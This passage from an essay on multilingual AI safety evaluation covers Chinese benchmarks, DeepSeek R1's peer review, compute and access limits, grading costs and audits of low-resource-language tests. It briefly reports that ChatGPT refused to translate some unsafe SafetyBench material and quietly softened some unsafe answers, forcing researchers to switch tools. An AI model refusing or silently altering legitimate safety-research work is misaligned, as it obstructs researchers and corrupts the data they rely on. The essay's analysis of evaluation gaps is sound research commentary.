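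A safety benchmark's data may remain in Chinese. FLAMES, one of the benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, tests models for standard kinds of harm and for adherence to Chinese values such as harmony and benevolence. ChatGPT gave unacceptable responses to 53 percent of the FLAMES prompts, compared with 1.6 and 3.1 percent on two other Chinese-language tests. Those tests also used simpler prompts, so cultural knowledge may explain only part of the difference. A reader who doesn't know Chinese can check the percentages but can't judge whether the prompts test harmony fairly.

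Translation caused more trouble for SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English. ChatGPT refused to translate some of the unsafe material and made some unsafe answers milder, so the team switched to the Chinese service Baidu Translate. They also dropped a category of politically sensitive questions because the right answers in Chinese and English systematically differed. English readers would therefore see no score on the subjects where the two versions disagreed most.

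R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, received outside scrutiny in English. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 with an English preprint and weights that anyone could download. *Nature* published a revised version of the preprint that September, after eight specialists had reviewed it. The reviewers objected that the paper included too little about safety tests, so the DeepSeek team explained how it had assessed the model's safety and how the model compared with rivals. *Nature* also published the reviewers' reports and the team's replies.

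The review of DeepSeek's model worked because the company's researchers could write a paper and answer critics in English. The reviewers could notice that safety information was missing without knowing Chinese, but they would have needed Chinese to judge the model's answers to Chinese users. A Chinese engineer who doesn't read English would have had trouble following the exchange about a model built in her own country. The review also came months after the release, when people around the world were already using the model.

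### Access, computing power and money

Many outsiders who are fluent in English can't check safety claims either. The press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026) includes a statement that fair access to computing power and data is essential for India and the Global South. If lack of access is the main obstacle, translating system cards would do little to help outsiders check safety claims.

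This argument is most convincing for the gravest risks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are mostly in English. Developers keep many of these tests private because the questions could be dangerous, and export-control laws can restrict who may see them. A Brazilian virologist with excellent English might therefore not be allowed to read the original test, even if they were the ideal person to write a Portuguese version.

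Computing power is less of an obstacle for small tests. Gaikwad's experiment ran on a laptop in about two hours, though it used a small open-weight model far weaker than the ones most people use. It was quick partly because programs did the translating and labeling, and it lacked a Yoruba speaker to check six answers.

Paying speakers costs more, but not always a lot. Mustafa and Wu report that one project paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt prompts into 28 languages. Suppose that a grader earns the same and needs two minutes for each answer. Grading 300 answers would then take ten hours:

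cost per language = 10 hours × $19 to $54 = $190 to $540

This expense would matter to a volunteer but barely to a large AI company. Building a dataset from scratch takes more resources. A hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages required more than 20 institutions and a grant.

The joint exercises had working models, computing power and government backing, but most languages still had few human judges and little cross-checking. Japanese has many educated speakers, so the limit there was presumably staff time, which more funding could provide. For UbuntuGuard, Abdullahi and colleagues blame a scarcity of available experts who are native speakers, which funding can't fix quickly. Lack of money therefore explains more of the shortage in Japanese than in Hausa.

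Some checking needs little money and no special access to models. For *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a team based largely at African institutions started with about 1,500 papers and selected 50. They had Claude narrow 242 candidates to 70, then checked that it had not rejected anything useful. Using an LLM saved them a great deal of reading. They found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for other multilingual regions. Their search terms were in English, so they would have missed most work in other languages.

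Onuoha and colleagues didn't need access to any model for their audit either. They recommend that developers who cite a multilingual test report how many items it had in each language they make a claim about, how those items were produced and who verified them. For Hausa in TukaBench, a developer would report 300 items, machine-translated from English and then edited by native speakers.
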